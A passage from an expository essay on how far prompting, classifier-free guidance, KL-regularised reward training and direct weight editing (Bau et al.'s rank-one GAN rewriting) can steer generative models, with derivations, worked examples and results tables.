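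A person who wants to change a rule, however, has to know where it is and what else depends on it. Fine-tuning requires examples of the result, which a designer can often supply without understanding the network. Bau (2020) acknowledges this difficulty in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, where he writes that most of his ideas for editing networks have failed and that edits which generalise are hard to find.

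A sceptic could reply that the whole approach is a roundabout way of making up for missing pictures. The lamp paper partly supports this view. Cui and colleagues started with one channel, but their best unlit lamps came from a second network that they trained on 'before' and 'after' pictures. They used the channel mainly to create that data set, which nobody had, but they could not have created it without first finding the channel.

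Marks suggests that editing might still work better in some situations. Suppose people fine-tune a language model to write better economics papers by rating its drafts. The ratings could reward persuasiveness as well as accuracy. If researchers could find separate mechanisms for the two inside the model, they could strengthen accuracy alone, without judging each paper correctly. An edit might also need fewer examples and work better on inputs unlike those used to make it. Marks calls this speculation and doesn't find it especially compelling. I think that's fair for the economics papers, since nobody has shown that a network has cleanly separate mechanisms for accuracy and persuasiveness.

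The clocks are a better test of whether more data is enough, because Güzelant and colleagues tried it. They built a training set of 10,406 clock pictures that covers nearly every minute of the twelve-hour dial and doesn't favour ten past ten. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, with the time written in the prompt. Accuracy stayed below 1%. In another run on the same pictures, they replaced the written time with two new tokens, one for each hand, computed from the sine and cosine of the hand's angle. They also restricted each token's influence to the relevant part of the picture during much of the training. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks. Without the restriction, it was about 10%. With the angle supplied as a plain number, it was again below 1%, probably because 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but almost the same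 direction on a dial.

In this case, fine-tuning worked once the model had a usable way to receive the request, so the missing pictures were not the main obstacle. Someone had to know that a clock's time is a pair of angles and build that knowledge into the input by hand, without having to find or rewrite a rule inside the network.

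## How far can prompting, guidance and further training move a model?

Few people can build a new kind of input into an image generator, as Güzelant and colleagues did for clocks. Someone who wants a different picture usually types a different prompt. Developers have two stronger tools that still stop short of editing. Guidance is a setting that makes an image generator follow its prompt more closely, and further training uses scores for the model's outputs. In their ideal forms, prompting, guidance and further training all multiply the probabilities that the model already assigns, so it is hard for any of them to produce outputs that start with almost no probability.

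### A prompt changes the odds

A prompt c replaces the model's distribution p(x) with the conditional distribution p(x | c). For a language model this is literal: given the first ten tokens of a text, it samples the rest according to their probability after those ten. An image generator trained on captioned pictures learns which pictures go with which captions, and Bayes' rule describes the result:

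p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the earlier bedroom example, nine lamps are lit for every unlit one. Suppose the words "unlit lamp" appear in the captions of one in a hundred pictures of an unlit lamp and, through carelessness, one in a thousand pictures of a lit one. The caption then multiplies the odds of unlit to lit by ten, from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9. A model that matches this data perfectly will draw an unlit lamp in 10 out of 19 requests for one, or about 53%. A larger network wouldn't improve on that, because the captions are unreliable.

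Adding words to the prompt can help. If "in daylight" is three times as common in captions of unlit lamps as in captions of lit ones, and independent of the first phrase, adding it raises the odds of an unlit lamp to 30 to 9, or 77%. But the prompter has to find words that people actually used to caption such pictures.

### Turning the prompt up

Guidance raises the caption's factor to a higher power. An early version needed a separate classifier, which had to learn to recognise noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise in a picture both with and without a label. Deleting 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and deleting half worked worse. To generate a picture, the program runs the network twice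 at every step and combines the two predictions:

ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, ε(z, c) is the noise predicted with the prompt, ε(z) is the noise predicted without it, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 this is ordinary prompting. At higher values, the program takes the prediction with the prompt and pushes it further away from the prediction without one. If the network is exact, the difference between the two gives the direction in which the caption becomes more probable. The distribution that guidance is supposed to sample from is therefore

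p(x) · p(c | x)^(1 + w), rescaled to sum to one.

In the lamp example, w = 1 would multiply the odds by 100 instead of 10, so the model would produce an unlit lamp 92% of the time. With w = 3, it would do so 99.9% of the time.

Ho and Salimans tried strengths from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 pictures at each strength. They measured FID and the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier can label the pictures confidently. These are some of the results for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 steps per picture:

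| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved the FID, so it evidently compensated for some of the network's errors. If the network had matched the data exactly, guidance could only have moved its pictures away from the data. At w = 4 the pictures were easier to recognise than with weaker guidance, but the FID was three times as high as with none. Ho and Salimans saw less variety and oddly saturated colours in the strongly guided pictures.

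The loss of variety also affects things the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose someone asks for "a bedroom", and a picture with a lit lamp is 20% more likely to have that caption than one with an unlit lamp. Suppose also that ordinary prompting gives 10% unlit lamps. Ideal guidance with w = 4 multiplies the odds against them by 1.2⁴, about 2.1, which cuts their share to about 5%. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes this as systematic suppression of the rarer kinds of picture among those generated from one prompt.

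In practice, guidance doesn't quite sample from the ideal distribution. The program applies the formula to noisy pictures at every step, and reweighting noisy pictures is different from reweighting clean ones and then adding noise. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) analysed this mismatch in simple one-dimensional cases. According to the summary in *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), strong guidance pushed the samples towards the edge of the distribution for the prompt, and even a small error in the network could then push them well outside it. *Angle Domain Guidance* adds that with more dimensions and more classes, samples move to the edge for only some classes.

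Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a richer case exactly. They assumed that the pictures for a prompt form several clusters around a common centre, and that the model without a prompt is cruder and produces one broad cloud. Guidance then moves each cluster 1 + w times as far from the centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also crowds the samples towards the single picture that the guided model would produce from starting noise of all zeros. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that this crowding has a limit and observed both effects in large pretrained image models.

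Guidance can take a model beyond its training data, though the results are seldom desirable. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, report oversaturated colours and unrealistic artefacts at high guidance strengths in several versions of Stable Diffusion. Weakly guided pictures, however, tend to be blurry or incoherent. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) attributes part of this trade-off to using the same guidance strength for coarse structure and fine detail. Strong guidance on coarse structure caused most of the oversaturation and lost variety, while strong guidance on fine detail mainly improved quality, so the two can have separate strengths.

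### Training on a reward

Developers can also change the weights so that the model produces more of what people like, without supplying examples of it. A person or a program gives each output x a score r(x), called the reward, and training raises the average reward. Without a restraint, the model could end up producing nothing but the few outputs with the highest scores. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

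maximise Σ q(x) r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Now p is the model before this stage, which roughly matches its training data, and q is the model being trained. β is the penalty for each nat of divergence between them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check, which differ only in the source of the reward.

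The best q has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / (p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The expression p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of q\*, the objective becomes

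β ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is lowest when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as another case of Bayes' rule, where the original model is the starting belief and exp(r(x)/β) has the same role as p(c | x) does for a prompt.

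If every bedroom with an unlit lamp gets a reward of 1 and every other bedroom gets 0, training multiplies the odds of an unlit lamp by exp(1/β). Raising the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 takes a factor of 9, so β = 1 / ln 9, or about 0.455.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Share of unlit lamps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.455 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At β = 0.455, the even split has an average reward of 0.5, and subtracting the penalty of 0.455 × 0.511 leaves a score of 0.267. The unchanged model scores 0.1. Drawing only unlit lamps gives the full reward of 1, but the penalty of 0.455 × ln 10 reduces the score to −0.048.

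This gives the designer from the first section the 50/50 split that distribution matching would not. But two outputs with the same reward keep their original ratio. If nine in ten of the unlit lamps the model generates are in pitch-dark rooms, nine in ten still will be after training, unless the reward also favours bright rooms.

Anything with probability zero under the original model also stays at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. The KL penalty has the same effect. Its direction is the reverse of the one used in pretraining, so it is infinite if q produces something that p never does, but finite if q drops something that p does produce. A language model gives every string some probability, but very small probabilities are still hard to raise. If one bedroom in a million had an unlit lamp, β = 0.455 would raise that to nine in a million. Raising it to half would take a β of about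 0.072, and at that setting an error of 0.1 in the reward multiplies an output's odds by four. If training scores only the model's own outputs, an unlit lamp would also appear only about once in a million tries, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning on examples avoids this, because the examples come from outside the model.

The formula describes an ideal end point, but common algorithms only approximate the objective behind it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. It cites a finding that, for the same distance, the penalty gave a higher measured reward but no improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

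### What can a prompt reach?

None of this shows whether the prompts people actually type get them what they want. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Apple, study this question using control theory, the branch of engineering that is used to work out, for example, which positions a robot arm can reach. They treat a conversation as a machine and the user's messages as its control input. The conversation starts from some opening text, the user sends a message, the model replies, and a program measures one property of the reply, such as how formal it is.

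A value of that property is reachable from a given opening if some series of user messages produces it within a given number of turns. The model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every opening. Since nobody can test every opening, Cheng and colleagues require reachability from only 90% of them in their experiments.

They estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the scale into N bins, send the model randomly chosen messages and record which bins the replies fall into. The question is how many samples they need before an empty bin means something. Suppose a bin catches at least a fraction p of replies (here p is just a threshold). One sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is therefore at most N(1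 − p)^m. Keeping this below δ, and taking at least one sample per bin, gives

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With 10 bins and δ = p = 0.05, the second term is 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The bound applies without any knowledge of how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by running the procedure 200 times and comparing the results with 10,000 replies. About 40 samples would have been enough there. Testing controllability takes many more samples. Their settings require at least 57 openings, and each opening needs more than 104 samples to keep the overall error below 5%.

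For the formality task, they asked three small language models for a story with a target formality between 0 and 100%, as scored by another neural network. After each reply, the user's next message gave the measured score and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. When the first message contained only the request, none of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns. When it also included five worked examples, Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B covered the whole scale, but Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot in response to the feedback. When asked for 96.31%, Qwen3-4B scored 99.6% or more on each of its first four tries. It kept rewording an instruction to proceed to a designated location, and its last try repeated a sentence it had already used.

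Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B could be steered to 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B to 18% and Qwen3-4B to 7%. But Qwen3-4B was the only one of the three to pass a test that asked for an even or odd number.

The image generators had trouble with counting and placement. When the prompt called for between 0 and 20 of an everyday object on a white background, the best of them, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects. When the prompt specified a corner, the models tended to put the object in the centre.

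FLUX-s and SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, so they are controllable by the formal definition (although the main text of *GenCtrl* calls the task uncontrollable). But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A program that returned random pictures regardless of the request could pass the same test. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure whether outputs follow requests, which they call calibration and which surely matters more to users.

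### How much does "unreachable" prove?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that control over generative models is fragile. However, their guarantees cover only the messages they sampled, which in each task came from a few templates with the requested value filled in. They acknowledge that the guarantees do not carry over to a different set of inputs, and a skilled prompter isn't restricted to templates. Improving the prompt with five worked examples took two models from partial to full coverage of the formality scale without changing the weights. Cheng and colleagues also confirmed that some input does reach the formality values they requested.

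With the threshold set at p = 0.05, the bound also ignores any result that appears in fewer than 5% of samples. If one message in a hundred produces the value, there is a 35% chance that none of the 104 samples will include it. If one in a thousand does, the chance is 90%. An expert's prompt could easily be rarer than that among random messages. So "unreachable" here means that this kind of request rarely or never produces the value. That is still useful to a company whose customers will type this kind of request, but it doesn't establish a limit on the model.

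The tests also left out frontier systems, and none of the language models had more than 14 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*. Within the Qwen family, coverage of the formality scale rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But given a single bare request, even the largest missed the target formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 if formality were random.

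### Producible, but can anyone get it?

A picture that some prompt would produce is not much use to a person who can't find the prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two problems. Let r be a user's satisfaction with an output. The shortfall between the best output imaginable and the one the user ends up with splits into two parts:

total shortfall = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user got)

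Vafa and colleagues call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. If a designer would rate the ideal bedroom 10, the best one the model can produce 9, and the best one she managed to get 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model that could produce better bedrooms would hardly help her, because most of the shortfall comes from steering.

The second gap is hard to measure on its own because nobody knows the best picture a model can produce for a given user. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a picture with the model, showing it to a person, and asking that person to get the same model to reproduce it. The model had already produced the picture, so the producibility gap was zero.

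The study tested ten image generators with 554 goal pictures and 277 participants, who each had five attempts to match a goal. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Luma's Photon Flash.

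Poor descriptions are only part of the explanation, because participants often described what they wanted well enough and the model still drew something else. For 54% of first attempts, the judges thought the prompt described the goal picture better than the picture it had produced.

Participants' best attempts were on average 23% better than their first, as measured by an automatic similarity score. But taking the best of several attempts would help even someone who learned nothing. To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With as many rewrites as the humans had, it achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Much of what looks like skill at prompting may just be the result of making more attempts.

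A smaller study found something similar for text. Participants had to get one of five language models to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a goal headline, without using any words that appeared only in the goal. Judges were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five, and the last attempt was no more likely than chance to beat the first.

The task is stricter than ordinary use because participants had to match one particular picture, including details that came from the random starting noise. Someone who wants a bedroom with an unlit lamp would accept thousands of different pictures. Even the original caption would give a different picture with different noise. When Vafa and colleagues restricted a model to a single random seed, people could steer it better, but it could produce a narrower range of images. Letting people choose the seed made no significant difference. The study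 also used no image generators newer than 2024. Current models follow prompts better, so the 60% would probably be lower today.

Vafa and colleagues also tried letting people steer without words. After an initial prompt, the program offered two variations of the current picture, made by randomly changing the starting noise and the vector that encodes the prompt. The user picked one or kept the current picture, for up to five rounds. The program learned how large the changes should be at each point through reinforcement learning on simulated users. In a study with 500 participants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first one 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. The average improvement was about twice as large as with prompt rewriting, and about two and a half times as large for abstract tile patterns, which are hard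 to put into words. About half of the extra gain on ordinary pictures came from letting people choose between pictures instead of describing them, without the reinforcement learning.

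## How can one learned rule be rewritten in an image generator?

Before anyone can rewrite a single rule, such as what goes on top of a tower, they have to find it in the network. The researchers who rewrote the tower rule had started with something simpler, switching off parts of a network to see what disappeared from its images.

### Switching units off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that each draw one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. A layer of such a generator produces several hundred feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers laid over the picture. They call each map a unit. (The channel that dimmed the bedroom lamps controlled a map like this.)

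To find out what a unit does, researchers had a separate network label the objects in 1,000 generated pictures, pixel by pixel. They marked the area where the unit's output was high, then divided its overlap with each kind of object by the total area the two covered together. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched varied widely in colour, material and viewpoint.

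A match between a unit and a table doesn't show that the unit causes the table, so Bau and colleagues also forced groups of units to zero. In the conference-room generator, zeroing 20 of the 512 units in one layer erased most of the people, and zeroing other groups of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room chairs. The researchers suspect that objects are hard to remove when nearly every training picture contains them.

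Zeroing units can also repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units that were active where pictures had distortions. On pictures where these units were highly active, zeroing them cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

To add a door to an image of a church, the researchers activated 20 door units at a point on the wall, and a door appeared there in a size, angle and style that suited the building. When they made the same change in the sky or on a tree, it faded in later layers and no door appeared. In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, Bau compares this dependence on context to an "if" statement in a program. He spent several nights looking for where the network stores that rule.

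### A layer as a memory

His answer relies on an idea from the 1970s. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson had independently described how a matrix can store associations between pairs of vectors. Bau and colleagues proposed in 2020 that each layer of a generator works in this way. The layer receives a key k, which identifies a context, and returns a value v, which determines what to draw there:

v = W k

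In one typical layer, the key is the 512 numbers at a single location in the layer's input. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys. The value is 2,304 numbers, 256 for each location in a 3 × 3 patch. Later layers turn these numbers into a piece of the picture. The weights W therefore form a table of 2,304 rows and 512 columns, with about 1.2 million entries.

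Storing associations in a matrix is easy if the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each pair then contributes a column vector times a row vector:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₂ gives v₂, because k₂ᵀk₂ is 1 and the product of k₂ with every other key is 0. But 512 dimensions have room for only 512 directions at right angles, and real contexts overlap. The top of a dome has a lot in common with the top of a spire. Kohonen's solution was to accept some error and choose the W that minimises the total:

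Σ ‖vᵢ − W kᵢ‖²

The columns of the matrix K are the keys, the columns of V are the values, and C = KKᵀ. C measures how often and how strongly the keys point in each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives W₀C = VKᵀ, where W₀ is the best set of weights.

### Overwriting one entry

Suppose a designer wants the key k\* to return a new value v\*. The new weights W₁ must satisfy W₁k\* = v\* exactly and otherwise keep the total error on the old pairs as low as possible. This is a constrained least-squares problem. Lagrange's method for constraints adds one term to the earlier condition, with an unknown vector Λ:

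W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Since VKᵀ equals W₀C, subtracting the earlier condition leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement W₁k\* = v\* then determines Λ, and the full answer is

W₁ = W₀ + (v\* − W₀k\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The column vector v\* − W₀k\* is the difference between the output the designer wants and the layer's current output. The row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how strongly each input triggers the correction. Multiplying the column by the row gives a rank-one update.

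The row vector depends on the key and on C, but not on v\*. Each context therefore has its own direction in the weights, whatever value the designer stores there. Bau and colleagues describe one rule as one line of memory. With the direction fixed, editing the layer above requires choosing only 2,304 numbers instead of 1.2 million.

The derivation assumes that training has left the layer with the least-squares weights. Bau and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, although the training loss of a GAN contains no least-squares term. But the formula doesn't depend on this assumption. If the old values are simply whatever the layer returns now, W₀ reproduces them with zero error, which is the minimum, and every step of the derivation still holds. The formula then gives the edit that disturbs the layer's present outputs least. It is less certain that a key corresponds to a context a person would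 recognise, or that a small disturbance inside the network is also small in the picture.

### An example with two directions

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs returns its input unchanged, so W₀ is the identity matrix. If the layer has received the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The designer wants the key (1, 1) to return (1, 3) instead of (1, 1), so the missing part is (0, 2). C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), because the common direction counts for a quarter as much, and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 1.25. The update has a first row of zeros and a second row of 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.4, 1.6). The new matrix is

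W₁ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]

and it does turn (1, 1) into (1, 3). Leaving C out of the formula would also achieve this, with the matrix [[1, 0], [1, 2]], but the damage to the old keys is different:

| Key | Times met | Old output | Output after the edit | Output if the edit ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | new | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

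With C, the edit shifts the output by 0.4 for the common direction and by 1.6 for the rare one. Without C, it shifts both by 1. Over the five old cases, the squared error is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with C and 5 without it. Because this kind of edit protects what the model draws often, its side effects are most likely to appear in things the model seldom draws.

### Copy, paste and context

A real layer does more than multiply by W. It also adds constants, sets negative numbers to zero, normalises, and rescales its channels according to the picture's latent code. No formula gives Λ for all this together. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the direction d = C⁻¹k\* from the linear case and search for the Λ that minimises

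‖v\* − f(k\*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

where f is the whole layer. The obvious way is to adjust Λ by gradient descent. They got more contained edits by letting gradient descent change any weight in the layer, and removing everything outside the permitted direction after every ten steps. When they adjusted Λ directly in a church generator, the parts of the picture that should have stayed the same changed several times as much.

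An object usually covers many locations, so it involves many keys. The program can allow several directions at once, and the number of directions is the rank of the edit.

Users of the program see none of this mathematics. To put hats on horses, a user works through three steps:

- **Copy.** The user paints over a rider's hat in one generated picture, and the program stores the layer's output there as the new value.
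- **Paste.** The user places the hat on a horse's head in another picture, which tells the program which keys should return that value.
- **Context.** The user marks a few more horses' heads in other pictures, and the program uses what they have in common to set the direction d.

If the user marked only one picture, it would be unclear whether the edit should apply to all horses' heads or only to heads like that one. Marking several examples helped most with an edit that replaced church domes with trees. The edit changed 48.7% of the dome pixels when it was based on several examples, compared with 39.7% when it was based on one.

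The choice of layer also matters, because treating each location as a separate key makes sense only if neighbouring locations don't depend much on each other. To test this, Bau and colleagues generated small patches in isolation and compared them with patches of the same size cut from whole images. In StyleGAN2, layers 6 to 11 performed best on this test.

### Is it better than fine-tuning?

Bau and colleagues tested three edits on StyleGAN2 generators. Two replaced the domes on churches, one with spires and the other with trees. The third made a face generator produce open-mouthed smiles. For each test, they generated 10,000 images and used other networks to count the dome pixels that had changed and the faces that smiled.

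They also used LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the picture changed. LPIPS compares two pictures by their features in a neural network, and is zero if the pictures are identical. The table gives this score in brackets, and lower is better.

| Method | Domes to spires | Domes to trees | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 78.4% |
| Rewriting along fixed directions | 92.0% (0.02) | 48.7% (0.03) | 84.4% (0.04) |
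| Changing one layer in any direction | 80.7% (0.29) | 41.3% (0.45) | 90.9% (0.30) |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% (0.36) | 10.2% (0.31) | 85.8% (0.40) |
| Copying pixels to matching places | 70.0% (0.08) | 46.4% (0.09) | 94.8% (0.32) |

For the domes, rewriting changed far more of the target than fine-tuning did, and far less of everything else. The row for one layer without fixed directions shows that restricting the edit to one layer accounts for most of the gain in dome pixels over fine-tuning, while restricting the direction accounts for the low scores for change elsewhere.

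The results for smiles are less impressive. More than three quarters of the faces already smiled before the edit, which added only six percentage points. Fine-tuning added slightly more, and copying pixels added the most. Rewriting was better at leaving the rest of the face unchanged. When people compared pairs of pictures for realism, they preferred the fine-tuned face only 8.7% of the time, and they were about evenly split between the rewritten face and the original.

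Judges preferred the unmodified church to the one with spires in 63.8% of pairs, so the edit lost some realism. They did not judge the tree edits, which were supposed to look unrealistic. The pixel counts are also a generous measure. The labelling network checked whether a dome had turned into something it classed as a building or a tree, so the 92.0% mostly reflects the disappearance of the domes, not the quality of the spires. The spire edit needed ten directions while the tree edit needed one, so "one rule, one line of memory" is not always literally true.

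### Watermarks and reflections

The church generator had learned to draw watermarks, and Bau and colleagues used their removal to compare rewriting a rule with switching units off. Of 1,000 pictures from the original generator, 64 had visible text across the middle and 26 had it along the bottom. The researchers marked the text in ten pictures and found the units that best matched it.

| Change to the generator | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
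|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit removed all the visible text and changed little else, although the researchers had taken its target from a single picture that they had cleaned by zeroing 30 units. It generalised better than the method that supplied its example. (No watermarks in 1,000 pictures is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000.)

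Bau and colleagues changed a learned relation between two distant parts of an image. A GAN trained on kitchens draws bright reflections on tabletops when a wall has windows, and switching on its window units adds both a window and reflections. The researchers generated 15 kitchens in two versions, with and without bright windows, and marked surfaces far from the windows where the light differed. They then searched each layer separately for a rank-one change that would make those surfaces dark when the window was there and bright when it wasn't, and kept the result from layer 6, where it worked best.

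In the edited generator, adding a window dims the reflections and removing it brightens them. This is good evidence that the network had stored the relation in a way that a very small change can reverse. It is weaker evidence for the memory formula, because the direction came from the search rather than from C and a chosen key. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with no count of how often the reversal works.

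### New combinations of old parts

The clearest example of an edit going beyond the training data puts hats on horses. Bau and colleagues report that the original generator never drew a horse in a hat and that the training pictures contain none, though it is hard to check two million horse pictures for hats. The edited generator draws hats on horses of different shapes, in different poses and settings. The published examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they are the twelve pictures out of 1,000 that best match the context the user marked.

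However, the generator could already draw both hats and horses, and the edit linked a context to a value that the network already produced elsewhere. The copy step limits users to objects the model can already draw, because they can only copy an object from an image it has generated.

GANs leave things out, which limits what a user can copy. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau compares the objects in generated pictures with those in the training data and finds that a GAN omits whole classes. In the slides for a talk, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, he shows the result of searching for the latent code that would reproduce a photograph of his kitchen. The best match had no microwave, stove or lamp. The failed search doesn't prove that the generator could never draw them, but a user can't copy an object unless it appears in a generated picture.

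Being able to draw both parts of a new combination isn't always enough. The church generator could draw doors and sky, but Bau still lists a door in the sky as a difficult case for rewriting. MIT News reports that some rules seemed impossible to edit and that some of the team's attempted changes didn't work. An edit that removed people's glasses left the side arms and the distortion from the lenses on some faces. Removing the main window from a church sometimes produced a wall with other details in its place.

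Each of these generators also covers a single narrow subject. The face generator was trained on 70,000 photographs and the church generator on 126,000, and none of the models took a prompt. In a generator that draws only churches, tower tops are much the same kind of object in every image. In a model that draws many subjects, an edit to tower tops would have to leave lighthouses, chess pieces and wedding cakes unchanged, and these experiments don't test whether it would.

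Later papers adapted the method for other purposes. *CreativeGAN* (2021) combined it with a program that spots unusual features in designs, so that a generator would produce more designs with those features. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the update to networks that recognise pictures. One edit made a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, so it could still recognise a car that had them. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same key-value formulation to correct classifiers. Researchers have also applied the update to language models.

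### Changing a shape

Copying and pasting can give a cat rabbit ears only if some generated picture contains the right ears. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) lets users change shapes instead. A user drags a few points on a generated picture, for example to stretch a cat's ears, and the program warps the picture to match. After about ten such edits, training adjusts the generator's weights so that the same latent codes produce the warped versions.

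Wang and colleagues first tried two better-known methods, and both failed. They trained the GAN further on fewer than ten edited pictures, and they searched for a latent code that would produce the warped picture. When the warp called for drastically different eyes, the search found only a cat with somewhat bigger ones. So the original generator apparently had no easy way to draw the shape, but changing its weights reproduced it closely.

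Their method drops the key statistics C. It adds a product of two narrow matrices to one layer,

W′ = W + UV

and learns both by gradient descent. The narrow dimension is 50, so the update has a rank of at most 50. With a rank of 1 or 5, the new ears lacked sharp outlines.

A network can easily memorise ten examples, so Wang and colleagues generated more from each one. In StyleGAN, the latent code for the early layers controls shape and the code for the later layers controls colour and texture. For each edited cat, they kept the first code and drew the second at random. This gave them an unlimited number of cats with different fur but the same outline, so the user's warp fits all of them. With this method, four to six edits worked nearly as well as ten.

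They tested eight shape changes on generators of cats, horses and houses, with five edited pictures held out for each. This table gives the average distance between the outlines in the generated picture and those in the user's edit, so lower is better.

| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 method, rank 1 | 9.75 | 7.51 | 11.81 |
| The 2020 method, rank 50 | 8.98 | 9.27 | 10.84 |
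| One layer, rank 50, with random textures | 5.07 | 3.87 | 5.19 |
| All weights, with random textures | 4.49 | 3.23 | 4.63 |
| All weights, without random textures | 7.61 | 5.28 | 6.71 |

The 2020 method did poorly here, as expected, since it was designed for copying and pasting. The last two rows are more interesting. Changing all the weights had failed in the church experiments, but here it gave the most accurate shapes once the training examples varied enough. This suggests that fine-tuning failed on the domes partly because it had so little to learn from, though it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the tasks and generators were different. Restricting an edit to a few directions can stop a network memorising its examples, and so can supplying more varied examples.

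A low-rank edit still has practical advantages. It takes up about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 60 for a full set of weights, and users can combine edits by adding them together:

θ_new = θ + α₁(θ₁ − θ) + α₂(θ₂ − θ) + …

Here θ is the original set of weights, θ₁ and θ₂ are edited versions, and each α controls the strength of one edit. Adding a face-shape edit to an eye-shape edit produced cats with both changes. Each edit takes 20 to 40 minutes of training, so it is slower to make than a copy-and-paste edit.

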